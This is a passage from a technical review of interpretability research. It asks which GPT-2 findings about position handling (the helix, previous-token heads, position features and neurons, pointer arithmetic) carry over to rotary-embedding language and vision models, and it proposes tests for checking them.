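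Another possible explanation is that the heads have different inputs. A previous-token head in the first layer of a small model can only compare position vectors, while L4H11 can also use the outputs of GPT-2's earlier heads. Checkpoints from a large model with learned positions would help decide between these explanations. If Li is right, the large model's previous-token heads should be antisymmetric early in training and become symmetric later.

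### Learned and rotary positions in vision transformers

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) compares four image models with learned positions and four with rotary embeddings. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, here a 14-by-14 grid, and processes them like tokens. In the rotary models, half of each head's pairs rotate by the patch's row and half by its column. These models have no causal mask.

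Mannes and colleagues measured spatial structure by correlating the similarity of two patches' vectors with how close the patches are on the grid. Because neighboring patches often look alike, the researchers shuffled the image content and left the position signals in place. The learned-position models had spatial structure from the input onward, while in the rotary models it started near zero and developed over the first few layers.

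Sparse autoencoders trained on the learned-position models had 18 to 24 position features out of 3,840. Most of these position features cover a band of rows or columns. In one model, setting 20 of them to zero reduced a classifier's accuracy at identifying a patch's exact position from over 99% to 22.9%, while setting 20 random features to zero left accuracy at 99.1%.

A swapping experiment tested whether the models use these features to recognize images. Swapping the features with those of the patch at the same position in another image lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. Swapping them between patches of the same image, which scrambles the positions, lowered it by 24 to 31 points more.

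In the rotary models, Mannes and colleagues switched off rotation in the first six layers and left it on in the last six. By the last layer, 50% to 71% of the spatial structure had returned. A few heads accounted for much of this recovery, and most of them restored mainly row information or mainly column information. In one model, keeping head 6 unrotated in the last six layers reduced the recovery of row information by 5.2 points and of column information by 0.1 points.

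Part of this contrast follows from the design of the experiments. Switching rotation back on in the rotary model supplies position again, but nothing does so in the learned-position model after its position features are removed. Adding the position vectors to that model again in a middle layer would make the comparison fairer. But the design doesn't explain why particular heads specialize in rows or columns.

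One model that uses both schemes supports the general picture. Its position vectors provided most of the structure in early layers, and rotation provided most of it in late layers. Switching off rotation lowered the model's accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%, even though a classifier could still read patch positions from its vectors. A model can therefore contain position information that doesn't replace rotation.

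The rotary vision models appear to get absolute position from the edge of the image. A classifier identified a patch's row or column with 95% to 100% accuracy at the edges, but only 14% to 56% in the interior. These results don't apply directly to a language model, which has a causal mask and usually a start token.

### From a GPT-2 claim to a rotary test

The following procedure turns a GPT-2 finding into something an analyst can test in a rotary model.

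1. Decide whether the claim concerns behavior, an algorithm, weights or the information in the model's vectors.
2. Name the part of GPT-2 that the finding depends on. This could be the position table, position information in the values, the causal mask, an attention sink or none of these.
3. Work out what could play the same role in the rotary model. If nothing can, the original claim doesn't transfer, but a weaker one may.
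4. Run the same test on both models, with the same texts and the same treatment of the start token.
5. Test at least one other model with learned positions. If the finding fails there too, rotary embeddings are probably not the reason.

Li's results show how comparing rotary models with GPT-2 alone can mislead. Across all heads, Li correlated the rotational share with attention to the previous token, after accounting for the size of the antisymmetric part. The correlation was −0.21 in GPT-2 and 0.33 to 0.50 in the rotary models. It was also positive in OPT (0.35) and GPT-Neo (0.20), which have learned positions like GPT-2, so the position scheme alone doesn't determine the sign.

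### The helix

The helix found in GPT-2 is formed by the vectors in its learned position table. A rotary model has no such table, so the finding can't hold there as stated. The closest counterpart is the average residual stream vector at each position.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* measures this at the input to Pythia's middle layer, using 32 sequences, each with a start token and 127 random tokens. An analyst could look for a helix by fitting one fixed rotation and shift that turn each position's average into the next, then testing the fit on positions that were left out.

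The test should also leave out the start token and the first few positions, because their unusually long vectors could dominate the result. A random walk with steps of similar size makes a good control, since principal component analysis can turn ordinary smooth drift into wave-like curves. None of the rotary studies discussed here fits a helix in this way.

A clear helix still wouldn't show that the model uses it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* deletes the two main position directions from the residual stream in every layer. This removes 31% of the induction ability of GPT-2 small and about 2% in the medium and large versions. In three Pythia models, the same deletion removes 32%, 88% and 68%.

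These numbers don't establish that the position directions matter more in rotary models, because the deletion damaged the Pythia models' predictions in general. Their loss on ordinary text also rose by 4.2 to 9.3, compared with at most 0.4 in GPT-2. If the averages included the start token, the deletion may have disrupted the attention sink. Repeating it with directions calculated from later positions would test this.

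### Previous-token heads and how they work

The claim that a head attends to the previous token is about behavior, and that behavior requires only some way of identifying offset 1. The fixed-offset score and its random-token control work in any model, and heads in Gemma, Llama and Qwen pass both.

Counts of such heads are comparable only if the definition is the same, and the earlier counts for GPT-2 and Llama used different ones.

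A claim about how a head finds the previous token is a claim about its algorithm. GPT-2's L2H2 relies partly on a position signal in the residual stream, and the corresponding mechanism in a rotary model is rotation in fast pairs. The earlier tests with repeated words and shifted query rotation can distinguish these mechanisms, using a content head that relies on slow pairs as a control. Interventions already point to rotation in most of the rotary heads that researchers have tested.

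GPT-2 also has five early heads that re-encode position. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* shows that a linear function of the position table accounts for 61% to 67% of the variation in their output. The heads write this signal mostly in new directions, and later heads use it. Removing it raised the loss by 0.0117, about 38 times as much as removing the same directions from the output of other layer-1 heads.

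The same study found no such group in Gemma 2 2B and attributes this to rotary embeddings, which keep absolute position out of the values. This can't be the whole explanation, because three of GPT-2's five heads attend mainly to the start token, whose value is always the same. Their output varies with position because the amount of attention they give that token varies. A rotary head could do the same using the current token's distance from the start token. The lack of such a group in Gemma 2 2B therefore doesn't follow from rotary embeddings alone, and it has been shown only for that model.

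### Position features and neurons

A rotary model's input contains only token vectors, so any position features must form later, as they do in Gemma 2 2B. The rotary vision models had no features as selective as those in the learned-position models. This is weak evidence, because passing one rotary model's vectors through the autoencoder changed the measure of spatial structure by up to 0.214, even with no features removed.

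The swapping experiment from the vision study would also work for text. A researcher would replace one token's position features with those from the same position in another text, then with those from a different position in the same text. If the model uses these features for position, only the second replacement should have a large effect.

A rotary model may spread position information across many directions, so testing a single one is not enough. When Ruscio and colleagues removed the direction in Llama-3.2-1B's residual stream that best predicted position, the average leakage of absolute position into attention scores fell by only 3%, compared with 17% when they disabled 52 random heads.

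The finding that some neurons respond to position is about behavior, and Voita and colleagues found that such neurons don't require a position table. Gurnee and colleagues also studied Pythia-160m, but the position neurons they illustrate come from GPT-2.

Applying Voita and colleagues' mutual-information measure to Pythia would fill this gap. Shuffling the position labels would show how much mutual information to expect by chance, and leaving out the first few tokens would exclude neurons that only detect the start of the text. If the causal mask is the main source of position information, Pythia should have neurons that distinguish early positions from late ones but few or no oscillating neurons, as in the model trained without position vectors.

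### Pointer arithmetic

Pointer arithmetic, the algorithm proposed for GPT-2, copies a position vector. A rotary model has no such vector, so it would need a substitute to run the same algorithm. A substitute built from the causal mask would probably work best near the start of a text, where the mask provides the most precise information about position.

A researcher can test whether an induction head uses pointer arithmetic with a text in which "blue" occurs twice. At the second "blue", the researcher replaces the earlier heads' output with what they would have written if the first "blue" had stood elsewhere, but only in the input to the induction head's queries. If attention moves to the token after the new location, the head uses some form of pointer arithmetic. As a control, the researcher substitutes the earlier heads' output from another text with the first "blue" at its original position,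 which should leave the attention in place. None of the rotary studies discussed here includes this test.

### Verdicts on the GPT-2 findings

An empty cell means that the category doesn't apply.

| GPT-2 finding | Supported in rotary models | Contradicted | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position vectors form a helix | | As a claim about weights, since there is no position table | A helix in the average residual stream |
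| Some heads attend to the previous token | In Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Pythia | | |
| Early previous-token heads use a position signal in the residual stream | | In most tested heads, which rely on rotation | Heads in unrotated layers |
| A group of early heads re-encodes position | | In Gemma 2 2B | Other rotary models |
| Some features track position | In Gemma 2 2B, after the input | At the input, which has no position vectors | Whether the model uses them |
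| Some neurons respond to position | | | Rotary models in general |
| Induction heads use K-composition | In Pythia, with indirect support in Llama | | |
| Some induction heads may use pointer arithmetic | | Copying a position vector directly | Copying a substitute |

### Findings that don't depend on the position scheme

Many GPT-2 findings don't depend on the position table, so they can still hold in newer models that encode position differently. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens become increasingly common after about the halfway point of GPT-2 medium. Neurons that lower the probability of such a set become much more common at the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

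Even findings about position-related circuits can hold in a rotary model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* uses GPT-2's weights to divide its heads into groups. One group of 30 heads contains all five induction heads. Replacing the outputs of this group with their averages removed 94.7% of the model's induction ability, while doing the same to random groups of 30 heads typically removed 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, so other heads in the group also contribute. The experiment gave similar results in other models, including Pythia-2.8B, which uses rotary embeddings.

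When a finding fails to transfer from GPT-2 small to a rotary model, GPT-2 small may be the unusual one. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that behave alike across retrained copies of a model. The share that met their threshold was 4.16% in GPT-2 small, 1.23% in GPT-2 medium and 1.26% in Pythia-160m, which is a rotary model. Someone who compared only GPT-2 small with Pythia might have attributed the difference to the position scheme, but GPT-2 medium also uses learned absolute positions and its share is close to Pythia's.

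The best way to attribute a difference to position encoding is to compare models that are otherwise the same, like Li's small models. The vision study has one pair trained with the same recipe, and that pair shows the same contrast in where spatial structure first appears. GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B differ in size, training data and normalization as well as position encoding. For large models like these, an analyst can compare several models of each type and then change the rotation inside the rotary model. If the difference comes from rotation, this change should affect the result.
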